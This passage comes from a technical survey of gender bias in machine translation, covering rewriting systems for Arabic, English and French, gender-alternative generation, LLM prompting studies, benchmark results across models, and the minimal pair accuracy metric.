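so a fall from 90% to 45% is a reduction of 50%. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the first method to 95% with the second. It was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, which Google added at the same time. When the system showed two translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

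These are Google's own figures, and its post doesn't describe the test queries. The redesign covered only translation into English. Google launched English-to-Spanish on the same day with the older three-step method, probably because changing a person's gender in a Spanish sentence affects articles, nouns and adjectives as well as pronouns.

Coverage remained incomplete. In 2023, Google and Bing offered double translations only for short, ambiguous queries. In February 2025, Google Translate still used stereotypical genders when translating the Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse, although Finnish was one of the languages added in 2020.

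Rewriting the English without checking the source can also change pronouns that should stay the same. *GATE X-E* (2024), a test set for translation from languages that mark little gender, includes the sentence "His uncle talks to himself." In the Turkish source, "amcası" can mean "his uncle" or "her uncle", but the uncle is a man either way. The correct alternative is therefore "Her uncle talks to himself", whereas swapping every pronoun would give "Her uncle talks to herself".

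### Arabic speakers and listeners

A rewriter for Arabic has to change the endings of nouns and adjectives, and sometimes whole words. *Automatic Gender Identification and Reinflection in Arabic* (Habash, Bouamor and Chung, 2019) describes one for sentences in which the speaker uses "I". It takes an Arabic translation from any system and returns a masculine and a feminine version.

Four native speakers wrote the training pairs. They went through 12,000 subtitle sentences and marked whether the Arabic showed the speaker's gender. If it did, they rewrote the sentence in the other gender, replacing words but never adding or removing any. About 91% of the usable sentences didn't show the speaker's gender. Of the rest, 636 were masculine and 362 were feminine. Because this was so little data, the researchers added about 226,000 short artificial pairs, such as the masculine and feminine versions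 of "I was happy".

One design rewrote every sentence directly, letter by letter, while another first identified the speaker's gender and rewrote the sentence only if necessary. On human-written Arabic, the two-step design worked better, and direct rewriting introduced more errors than it corrected.

Direct rewriting worked better than the two-step design on Google Translate's output, raising BLEU from 11.18 to 12.08 for female speakers and from 11.91 to 12.54 for male speakers. Habash and colleagues report these as relative gains of 8% and 5.3%, but each is less than one BLEU point. They suspect that the two-step design did worse because its gender classifier was not trained on machine translations. The classifier labelled ten times as many of Google's sentences masculine as feminine, while the human versions were evenly split.

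In *Gender-Aware Reinflection using Linguistically Enhanced Neural Models*, Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2020) improved the results by giving the network grammatical information about the words, but 68% of the remaining errors were gendered words that the network failed to change.

*User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) then added the listener's gender, which Arabic also marks. A sentence can have four versions, because "I" and "you" can each be masculine or feminine. The system again has separate stages.

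1. A classifier marks each word that shows the speaker's or listener's gender.
2. If a word has the wrong gender, the system looks up its counterpart in the training data. If it isn't there, a program that inflects Arabic words tries next, and then a small neural network.
3. A language model chooses the most natural sentence from the resulting candidates.

On the test set, 88.9% of the system's changes were correct, and it made 86.7% of the changes that were needed. During development, 5.5% of its output sentences contained an error, and two thirds of these errors came from the classifier.

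Alhafni and colleagues also used the system to correct Google's translations of English subtitles. The table gives BLEU scores against reference translations for each combination of speaker and listener.

| Speaker and listener | Google Translate | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 13.59 | 13.71 |
| Woman to man | 13.15 | 13.64 |
| Man to woman | 11.38 | 13.30 |
| Woman to woman | 10.96 | 13.23 |

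Rewriting reduced the gap between the best and worst combinations from 2.6 points to 0.5. Most of the original gap came from the listener's gender. The speaker's gender probably matters less because first-person verbs in Arabic have the same form for men and women.

Users have to supply both genders. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022), a web tool based on this work, lets them enter both for Arabic or English text and highlights the words that mark gender.

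### Rewriting English with "they"

A third option in English is the singular "they". After translation from Turkish or Armenian, a program could change "he" and "she" to "they", so that the English, like the original, doesn't specify gender.

Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, built such a rewriter without hand-labelled training data. They searched 100 million Wikipedia sentences and kept about 15 million that contained pronouns of only one gender. A script then made a neutral version of each by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", and words such as "fireman" with "firefighter". A parser identified the verbs that had to change, as when "she grows" becomes "they grow". To choose between "their" and "them" for "her", the script used the sentence to which the language model GPT-2 assigned the higher probability. Sun and colleagues then trained a translation-style network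 on the resulting sentence pairs.

Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, independently did much the same with 2.3 million Reddit sentences, using a grammar checker to correct the verbs. Both teams measured word error rate, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to reach the correct version, divided by that version's length.

| Test sentences | No rewriting | Rules | Neural network |
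|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five mixed sources | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, WinoBias | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues, Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

The networks learned only from the rules' output, but in the second study the network made fewer errors than the rules. This is possible because the rules' mistakes are scattered among many correct examples of the same pattern. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the rules produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", while the network also changed "dances" to "dance".

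Nearly half of the errors made by Sun and colleagues' network involved spaces, emojis and other symbols rather than pronouns or verbs. Vanmassenhove and colleagues think their network did better because their rules produced cleaner training data. They also didn't count the removal of extra spaces as an error, which may explain a little of the difference.

These error rates are low partly because the task is easy in English. Sun and colleagues left out sentences about more than one person, and the other rewriter can't neutralise one person while leaving another unchanged. Few other languages have an agreed equivalent of "they". *GeNRe* (2025), a neutral rewriter for French, uses collective nouns instead.

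### A choice for each person

Two translations are enough for "The doctor had been busy", but not for "The secretary was angry with the boss." Either person could be a man or a woman, so there are four correct Spanish versions. If *n* people can each be masculine or feminine independently of the others, the number of versions is

$$\underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 2}_{n} = 2^n$$

Six people give 64 versions, and ten give 1,024.

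Ordinary speech does contain sentences like this. In *gENder-IT*, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021) labelled the people in 695 English sentences from TED talks as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and numbered the ambiguous ones, finding up to six in a single sentence. One sentence mentions two nurses, the speaker and a group of emergency physicians without giving the gender of any of them.

That would allow up to 16 versions, but the number depends on the target language. Vanmassenhove and Monti say this sentence has at least four in Italian, because "nurse" can be "infermiera" or "infermiere". The speaker's gender is ambiguous in "Why did I send her home?", but the sentence needs only one Italian translation because none of the Italian words show the speaker's gender.

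Researchers at Apple and the University of Southern California found a way to produce all the versions from a single output, which they describe in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*. Their system writes one translation with both forms wherever gender makes a difference:

$$\binom{\text{El secretario}}{\text{La secretaria}}\ \text{estaba}\ \binom{\text{enojado}}{\text{enojada}}\ \text{con}\ \binom{\text{el jefe}}{\text{la jefa}}$$

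Treating these three pairs of forms as separate choices would give eight sentences, four of them ungrammatical, such as "El secretario estaba enojada". The system therefore links each pair to an English word. The first two pairs belong to "secretary" and the third to "boss", so choosing a gender for the secretary sets both the noun and the adjective. If a text had six people of ambiguous gender, the user would make six choices instead of reading 64 translations.

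The system learns these links during training. Whenever it writes a pair of forms, one of its attention heads (components that weigh the source words at each step) should point to the right person. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} - \frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P_i(a_i)$$

where *k* is the number of pairs, *P_i(a_i)* is the weight that the head gives to the correct English word for pair *i*, and λ sets the importance of the links. The second term falls to zero as the weights approach 1.

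Few translations come with such pairs, so the researchers added them to ordinary training data automatically. One model found the people whose gender the English left open. Another rewrote the existing translation twice, once with all of these people masculine and once with all of them feminine, using Saunders and Byrne's lattice to prevent any other changes. The places where the two versions differed became the pairs. GPT-3.5 did this rewriting about as well in most languages, but using it on the full training set would have cost too much.

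The test combined sentences that need alternatives with sentences in which the gender is clear. In the table, precision is the share of sentences shown with alternatives that needed them, and recall is the share of sentences needing alternatives that got them. The BLEU gap is the difference in BLEU between the masculine and feminine versions. The last two columns give BLEU on a general test.

| Target language | Precision | Recall | BLEU gap, ordinary system | BLEU gap, new system | BLEU, ordinary | BLEU, new |
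|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 8.6 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 10.4 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 8.1 | 0.8 | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 12.5 | 1.1 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 5.3 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 11.6 | 3.2 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

The system reliably detected when to offer a choice, with little or no loss of general quality. The choices were less reliable, as only 38% to 62% of the pairs it produced matched those in the reference translations, though some of the mismatches must be acceptable differences in wording. It linked pairs to the right person at least 91% of the time.

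### Translations that avoid gender

Every version in this scheme makes each person masculine or feminine, which leaves out non-binary people. Adding a neutral form for each person would mean 3 to the power *n* versions for *n* people, or 729 for six. A translator can instead look for one wording that doesn't mark anyone's gender.

Making a translation gender-neutral in Italian usually means rephrasing it. "The doctors" can become "il personale medico" (the medical staff), and "my colleagues" can become "le persone con cui lavoro" (the people I work with). In *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2023) first asked 98 people what they thought of such translations. Respondents preferred the neutral version in 42.5% of the answers and the gendered one in 21%, and had no preference in the rest.

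Preferences varied by sentence. In a sentence about toxic metals, half of the respondents preferred "human beings" and 10% preferred "man". But when the neutral version changed the meaning by replacing "refugees" with "exiles", 37% preferred the gendered version and 23% the neutral one. Piergentili and colleagues suspect that some answers reflected support for inclusive language in general rather than a judgment of the wording.

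They then built GeNTE, a test set of 1,500 English-Italian sentence pairs from the European Parliament. Half don't specify the person's gender and should be translated neutrally. The other half do specify it, and the translation should keep it, since a system that made everyone neutral would lose information. Professional translators wrote neutral versions of the Italian sentences where they could. Two of the three translators who tried to neutralize a sentence about a woman whose sister is a Commissioner couldn't do it. The third replaced "has a sister" with "is closely related to".

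GeNTE doesn't treat every pronoun as a gender cue. For example, "It is up to an accused employer to prove his innocence" counts as ambiguous, because "his" refers to employers in general. WinoMT has no such category. However, GeNTE avoids sentences in which some people need neutral wording and others need gendered wording. Piergentili and colleagues edited such sentences so that everyone mentioned needed the same treatment.

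*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) uses the corpus's ambiguous sentences to test gender-neutral translation by prompted LLMs. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) extends the corpus to German, Spanish and Greek.

### Neopronouns in commercial systems

Some people use neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ey", in place of "he", "she" or "they". Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handled them. They put eight sets of pronouns into short English sentences and had native speakers check the translations into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian. (DeepL didn't offer Farsi.)

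The systems copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged about 58% of the time. When they translated them, they produced a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. Sometimes they didn't treat the word as a pronoun. One German translation of "Olivia found eir ring" was "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring", which makes "Eir" a type of ring.

The systems handled "they" better, but still had problems with it. When they translated it with an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was gender-neutral 65% of the time. Only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical.

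The systems also failed when English had a suitable word. They never translated the neutral Danish pronoun "hen" as "they", and used "he" in about 72% of cases.

Lauscher and colleagues also surveyed people of various gender identities about how a system should translate their pronouns. The most popular answer was to use a target-language pronoun associated with the same identity, but there was no consensus. For "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", some German speakers repeated the name, while others wrote "die Person", used the neopronoun "dey" or reworded the sentence to avoid a pronoun. The researchers therefore recommend letting users choose, and avoiding gendered pronouns when a system can't offer that choice.

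## Prompting large language models to translate gender correctly

Developers of a dedicated NMT system have to build in each gender option before anyone can use it. A speaker tag, for example, works only if the training data included them. With an LLM, users can make requests in ordinary words and change them from one sentence to the next.

An LLM generates its answer one token at a time, as an NMT decoder does, but its input can contain much more than the source sentence *x*. If *c* stands for the rest of the prompt, the probability of a translation *y* becomes *p(y | c, x)* instead of *p(y | x)*. This extra text might be an instruction ("the speaker is a woman"), a few sentences with good translations to imitate, or several pages of context. None of it changes the model's parameters. Some NMT systems can also read a preceding sentence, but only if they were trained on such input.

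### Small LLMs compared with NMT systems

Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, first measured how LLMs translate gender without special instructions. They tested Meta's Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and two models adapted to Catalan and Spanish, Åguila-7B and Flor-6.3B. All three are small for LLMs, with six to seven billion parameters, and are base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each prompt began with five ordinary sentences and their translations. The table compares these models with four NMT systems on WinoMT and gives BLEU scores on a general test.

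| System | Catalan accuracy | Catalan ΔG | Catalan BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔG | Spanish BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate (NMT) | 57.1% | 11.9 | 46.0 | 70.9% | 2.2 | 30.1 |
| NLLB-200 (NMT) | 60.9% | 6.1 | 38.6 | 67.2% | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| M2M-100 (NMT) | 51.5% | 19.6 | 40.4 | 57.9% | 18.2 | 25.4 |
| Mt-aina-en-ca (NMT) | 48.9% | 25.2 | 43.9 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B (LLM) | 48.0% | 26.2 | 32.9 | 53.1% | 23.6 | 23.5 |
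| Flor-6.3B (LLM) | 47.7% | 27.0 | 39.6 | 53.4% | 22.6 | 25.5 |
| Åguila-7B (LLM) | 46.1% | 25.9 | 30.3 | 49.3% | 30.8 | 19.5 |

Every LLM was less accurate on gender than every NMT system, although the weakest NMT system beat Llama-2-7B by less than a point. Poor overall translation quality doesn't fully explain the gap, since Flor-6.3B had a slightly higher Catalan BLEU score than NLLB-200 but its gender accuracy was 13 points lower.

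The ranking also depends on the test. On MuST-SHE, the set of TED talk sentences, Llama-2-7B used the correct Catalan gender for 91.1% of the words counted, compared with 89.5% for Google Translate. These sentences can reveal gender through names and word meanings as well as pronouns, so the LLMs' main weakness may be working out which of two people a pronoun refers to.

All the systems relied on stereotypes, with a ΔS between 24 and 36. Google Translate's Spanish accuracy had risen by almost 18 points since the 2019 test, but its ΔS had also risen, from 21.3 to 24.3. When the English had no gender cue, about 75% to 94% of the gendered terms in each system's translations were masculine. The feminine terms came mainly from stereotypically female examples.

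### Writing out the pronoun's referent first

Sant and colleagues then tried to reduce bias in Llama-2-7B-chat, a version of the same model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. They wrote six new prompts, each with five worked examples, and compared them with the original prompt.

| Content of the prompt | Catalan accuracy | Catalan ΔG | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
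| Ordinary examples (baseline) | 46.4% | 25.9 | 53.3% | 23.7 |
| Examples from MuST-SHE | 46.9% | 21.2 | 49.9% | 27.3 |
| The same, with an explanation of gender bias | 46.9% | 19.3 | 50.6% | 23.9 |
| Invented two-person examples | 46.6% | 15.6 | 49.8% | 24.3 |
| The same, with detailed reasoning ("human entity") | 54.5% | 9.9 | 59.5% | 14.1 |
| The same, with detailed reasoning ("agent") | 55.2% | 9.1 | 60.6% | 12.9 |
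| The same, with short reasoning | 58.8% | 8.4 | 65.0% | 9.7 |

Telling the model about gender bias in the prompt hardly helped. The prompt explained how English and Catalan differ, told the model to look for pronouns and names, and asked it to choose genders at random where there were none. Catalan accuracy rose by half a point, and Spanish accuracy fell.

The invented examples resemble WinoMT sentences but mostly go against stereotypes. Without reasoning, they cut the Catalan ΔG by ten points and left accuracy almost unchanged. The model evidently used more feminine forms without getting much better at choosing when to use them.

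Accuracy rose only when the examples showed the model how to work out the gender before translating, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The best prompt asked for a translation and added "Proceed step by step." One of its examples goes like this:

1. The English sentence is "The doctor congratulated the nurse saying his assistance was great."
2. A short line links the pronoun "his" to "the nurse", marks the nurse as male, and gives the Catalan "l'infermer", a male nurse.
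3. The full Catalan translation follows, with "l'infermer" in it.

After five such examples, the model writes its own linking line for a new sentence and then translates. If *z* is that line, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(z, y \mid c, x) = p(z \mid c, x)\; p(y \mid z, c, x)$$

The second factor resembles translation with the word-level labels of Stafanovičs and colleagues, except that the LLM produces its own label. If *z* wrongly links "his" to the doctor, the translation will probably contain the same mistake, but a user can read *z* and see why. The detailed prompts required the same reasoning in five numbered steps and worked less well, perhaps because a small model has more chances to go wrong in a long answer.

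In four of the five invented examples, the translation gives the two people different genders. This might stop the model from applying one person's gender to everyone, but WinoMT can't show whether it did. The examples also make the doctor a woman ("la doctora"), although the English leaves the doctor's gender open.

### Smaller gains on other tests

The best prompt raised WinoMT accuracy by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish. Sant and colleagues chose it because it did best on WinoMT, and its examples imitate WinoMT's sentences, so the other tests are a better guide to how well it works in general. Gold BUG has 1,717 real English sentences that people have checked. COMET is a quality score from a neural network, shown here on a scale of 100.

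| Measure | Catalan, baseline | Catalan, best prompt | Spanish, baseline | Spanish, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT accuracy | 46.4% | 58.8% | 53.3% | 65.0% |
| Gold BUG accuracy | 57.8% | 59.8% | 58.9% | 63.7% |
| MuST-SHE accuracy | 88.1% | 88.4% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| BLEU | 29.9 | 28.4 | 22.9 | 21.8 |
| COMET | 82.5 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 82.8 |

The gain was smaller on Gold BUG, at 2 to 5 points, and on MuST-SHE, at one point or less. On Gold BUG, the F1 score for women rose more than overall accuracy did, from 39.3 to 58.7 in Catalan and from 37.0 to 58.9 in Spanish.

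Sant and colleagues conclude that, with the prompt, Llama 2 handles gender as well as NMT systems do. This is nearly true on WinoMT, where it came within 2.1 points of the best system in Catalan (NLLB-200) and 5.9 in Spanish (Google Translate). But its translations were much worse in other respects. Google Translate's BLEU score was 17.6 points higher in Catalan and 8.3 higher in Spanish, and the prompt had slightly widened that gap.

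### Choosing examples that the model gets wrong

Worked examples can help without written reasoning if they suit the model. *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) looked for examples in which the model ignored the pronoun. Its main model was Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model from 2022 with 11 billion parameters. Unlike most LLMs, Flan-T5-XXL has both an encoder and a decoder.

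They measured the pronoun's influence with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input word contributed to an output word. Let *F* be the model's score for the output word, *v* the vector of the input word and *v′* a blank vector. The contribution of coordinate *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (v_i - v'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(v' + \alpha\,(v - v')\big)}{\partial v_i}\, d\alpha$$

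The method gradually changes the input from blank to its real value and adds up the effect on the score along the way. It then combines the coordinates into one number for the influence of one word on another, such as "she" on "mecánico".

Attanasio and colleagues report that the pronoun had about 14% less influence when the models mistranslated women than when they translated them correctly, with no such pattern for men. However, the caption of their results table defines the sign of the difference the other way round, which would reverse the finding, so the evidence about the cause is uncertain. Attanasio and colleagues also tested whether the scores are useful for choosing examples.

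They chose four of the WinoMT sentences in which the pronoun had the least influence, covering both genders and both kinds of stereotype. They translated these four by hand and put them at the start of every prompt. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen WinoMT sentences.

| Examples in the prompt | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔG | Spanish ΔS | German accuracy | German ΔG | German ΔS |
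|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 7.2 | 35.1 | 67.5% | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Four random | 68.9% | 4.1 | 22.2 | 67.4% | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| Four with low pronoun influence | 72.2% | 2.1 | 19.6 | 69.8% | 2.3 | −10.4 |

The chosen examples added 7.1 points in Spanish and random ones added 3.8, so just over half of the gain needed no interpretability method. The comparison may also slightly overstate the advantage of the chosen examples, because their reported result is the best of three ways of translating the second person in each example, while the result for random examples comes only from the version that assigned that person's gender at random.

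All the examples in the prompt came from the test itself. Flan-T5 translated a female clerk as the masculine "el secretario" without the examples and as the feminine "la empleada" with them, a change that Attanasio and colleagues attribute to the word "clerk" appearing in the prompt. With the examples, gender gaps narrowed for appraisers and therapists but widened for farmers and veterinarians.

The same study tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in June 2023, without examples. It scored 55.2% in Spanish and 48.3% in German, lower than Flan-T5 in both languages and lower in German than three of the four commercial systems of 2019.

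### Asking for a masculine and a feminine version

When the source leaves the gender open, a user can prompt the model for both a masculine and a feminine translation. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 70B for both translations of each sentence, with eight examples in the prompt. One example translates "I have friends who are orphans" into Spanish as "Tengo amigos huérfanos" (masculine) and "Tengo amigas huérfanas" (feminine).

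They tested the method on short sentences in nine languages, each with a masculine and a feminine reference translation. An LLM writes the second version with the first in its context, so it can copy everything except the gender and avoid the unrelated wording differences that were a problem in Google's early Turkish system. The table gives average BLEU scores.

| Output | Against masculine references | Against feminine references |
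|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, single translation | 40.1 | 28.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, single translation | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, masculine version | 41.6 | 30.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, feminine version | 31.8 | 39.6 |

Llama 2's feminine version scored almost 11 points higher than NLLB-200 against the feminine references, which shows that the model could produce feminine forms when asked. It doesn't show that Llama 2 was a much better translator, because NLLB-200 had to give one answer and usually gave the masculine one. The feminine version scored nearly as high as the masculine one in Spanish (59.1 and 59.9) but well below it in German (16.9 and 22.0).

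A good system should also preserve any gender the source specifies. If the English calls the mechanic "he", both the "masculine" and "feminine" versions should make the mechanic masculine. On sentences from BUG with a clear gender, 49.4% of the Spanish "masculine" versions had the right gender, compared with 34.2% of the "feminine" ones. In German, the figures were 70.6% and 52.4%. Asking for a feminine version apparently led the model to change genders that the source had specified, or to make other mistakes.

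Sánchez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model works out gender from the sentence instead of switching it mechanically. They base this on FLoRes, a general test set, where the feminine versions scored only 1.4 BLEU points lower than the masculine ones. This is weak evidence, because most FLoRes sentences contain no gendered references to switch. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* found such references in only 363 of the 1,012 Spanish sentences in a newer edition of the set.

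Sant and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Vanmassenhove in which ChatGPT still produced biased Italian translations even when explicitly prompted for alternatives.

### Inclusive forms in French

French has no settled equivalent of singular "they", but some writers use the pronoun "iel" and forms such as "infirmier.ière" for a nurse of any gender. In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) tested whether prompts could get LLMs to use them. They built a set of 2,418 English-French sentence pairs about 62 occupations, with masculine, feminine and inclusive versions of every French sentence.

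The study tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 with four prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a translation. The "moral" prompt also told the model that it was free of gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly, the "linguistic" prompt listed French inclusive forms, and the combined prompt included both additions. The table compares the plain and combined prompts. Its last column shows how many translations had an inclusive form, out of 806 sentences whose reference translation has one.

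| Model and prompt | BLEU, feminine | BLEU, masculine | BLEU, inclusive | Inclusive forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, plain | 42.3 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, combined | 42.1 | 44.7 | 37.1 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B, plain | 38.9 | 41.4 | 33.8 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, combined | 36.4 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 43.7 | 46.2 | 37.5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, combined | 42.8 | 45.2 | 38.3 | 42 |
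| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 51.4 | 55.9 | 45.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, combined | 50.6 | 55.3 | 45.9 | 86 |

In three of the models, the combined prompt raised the inclusive score by less than a point and lowered the feminine and masculine scores by up to a point. In Mistral, all three scores fell. The moral prompt alone lowered Llama 3.3 70B's feminine score by 6.4 points and its masculine score by 5.5. In Mistral and Llama 3.3, the added instructions even reduced the share of occupations with a feminine form.

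The best result, 86 of 806 sentences, is under 11%, but part of the target was unreachable. In 310 of the sentences, the English has no gender cue and is identical for all three French versions, so the version in the reference can't be determined from the source. The linguistic prompt also told the models to use inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested", and otherwise the classic masculine or feminine. Jourdan and colleagues added this instruction because the models had started making everything neutral. A source sentence with "they" contains no explicit request, so a model that wrote "il" was arguably following the prompt. Directly instructing the models to use "iel" for a particular person might have worked better.

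Gemma 2 also made a more basic error, treating singular "they" as plural. In 246 sentences with the pronoun, it mostly wrote a French plural such as "ils", and it still did so in nearly half of them with the better prompts. Some of the sentences allow a plural reading, but Jourdan and colleagues say most don't. A list of French pronouns can't correct this error because it comes from misinterpreting the English.

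### Neutral wording and new endings in Italian

Gender-neutral translation into Italian usually relies on existing words. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, researchers prompted GPT-4, a 2023 model, to translate the 750 GeNTE sentences that don't specify gender. According to Sant and colleagues, the study's extensive manual analysis showed that GPT-4 has the potential to produce gender-neutral translations.

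A prompt for neutral wording also has to specify when to keep gendered wording. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a challenge for Italian language models, includes GeNTE's gendered sentences for this reason. In the French experiment, the models tended to neutralise everything, which suggests that overuse of neutral wording is a real risk. How much rewording is needed also depends on the language. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* gives the example of "child", which is masculine or feminine in Italian ("il bambino", "la bambina") but always "das Kind" in German.

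Neomorphemes ask more of the model because it has to use endings that it has rarely seen. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* tests two Italian systems, one based on an asterisk and one on the schwa (ə). Applied to "the teacher", they give:

| Form | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | il maestro | i maestri |
| Feminine | la maestra | le maestre |
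| Asterisk | l\* maestr\* | l\* maestr\* |
| Schwa | lə maestrə | lɜ maestrɜ |

The model has to apply the new ending to every word that agrees with the person and to no other words. With the schwa, it must also distinguish singular from plural. A prompt can list the endings in a table of a few lines, whereas an NMT system would need training data with the new forms. The model may still follow the table inconsistently, and the French results give little reason for confidence in the smaller models of 2024.

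### Models from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies tested old models. *ConGA*, published in March 2026, compares TowerInstruct-7B, a 2024 translation LLM, with mBART, a 2020 encoder-decoder system. A linguist marked the gender of every person in the models' Italian translations of TED talk sentences.

| Gender in English → gender in Italian | TowerInstruct-7B | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Open → masculine | 215 | 221 |
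| Open → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine → feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine → masculine | 8 | 25 |

When the two models gave a gender to someone whose gender was unspecified, they chose the masculine about equally often, in 86% and 88% of cases. The LLM followed the cues in the English much better. It used masculine forms for women in 7% of the cases where it gave them a gender, compared with 22% for mBART. It could still be inconsistent, as when it translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine "asciutta" and the masculine "bravo" for the same person.

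*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, also from March 2026, includes stronger models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The researchers rewrote WinoMT in Basque, which has no gendered pronouns, and had the systems translate its 1,827 sentences into Spanish and French. All the LLMs and NMT systems favoured masculine forms.

To measure the imbalance, the researchers compared the translations with official employment figures for the Basque Country:

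$$\text{GRAPE-M} = \frac{\text{share of masculine translations}}{\text{share of men in the occupation}} - 1$$

A score of 0 means that the share of masculine forms matches the share of men in the workforce, and a score of 1 means that it is twice as high. Housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, had an average score of 23.4 in Spanish, which implies that about 85% of them were translated as men (24.4 × 3.5%). The same calculation gives slightly more than 100% for cashiers, so the figures can only be approximate. Nurses were the only group that several systems consistently translated mostly as women.

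The researchers also calculated the correlation between the share of feminine forms for each occupation and the real share of women in it, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| System | Basque to Spanish | Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200 (NMT) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Google Translate (NMT) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.25 |
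| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

GPT-5 was close to NLLB-200, a much smaller NMT system from 2022, and the other general-purpose LLMs in the table were well behind. A system can have a high correlation and still be biased. For example, if it translated 10% of housekeepers and 1% of mechanics as feminine, it would follow the order of the real figures but still make nearly everyone masculine.

These results show the models' default behavior, and a different prompt might produce better translations. The researchers set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning and used DeepSeek's non-thinking mode. More reasoning can't recover a gender that the Basque doesn't specify, but a model could detect the ambiguity and give both forms.

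A translation can also score well overall and still confuse readers about how many people it describes. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tested four open models of 8 to 22 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on English texts such as one that describes an architect and mentions "her day" and "her career trajectory". Participants read the Arabic, Russian or Romanian translation and counted the people in it. Higher translation quality wasn't associated with more accurate counts.

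None of these translation studies covers GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5, so their error rates may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested all three, but on stereotyped phrases instead of translations. It measured how often each model linked a phrase to the gender opposite to its stereotype. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 did this about equally often for masculine and feminine phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro linked feminine phrases to men far more often than masculine phrases to women, scoring 0.31 and 0.01 respectively.

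## Instruction tuning, fine-tuning and editing large language models

A prompt affects one request at a time, and users who don't ask for a particular gender get the model's default. Developers can change that default by training the model further on chosen examples, as Saunders and Byrne did with an NMT system, or by calculating a change to particular weights and applying it directly.

### Minimal pair accuracy and prior bias

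A correct translation in WinoMT doesn't prove that the model used the pronoun. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", a model might write the feminine "la bibliotecaria" because of "she", or because it associates librarians with women. Changing "she" to "he" shows which explanation is right, since only a model that uses the pronoun will switch to "il bibliotecario".

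Minimal pair accuracy (MPA) is the share of such pairs in which both translations have the right gender. Manna and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 paper, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* For *n* pairs,

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\, s_i$$

where *h_i* is 1 if the "he" version of pair *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *s_i* does the same for the "she" version. Two simple strategies that get half of the sentences right score zero:

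| Strategy | Librarian, "she" | Librarian, "he" | Accuracy | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | il bibliotecario (wrong) | il bibliotecario (right) | 50% | 0% |
| Always the stereotype | la bibliotecaria (right) | la bibliotecaria (wrong) | 50% | 0% |
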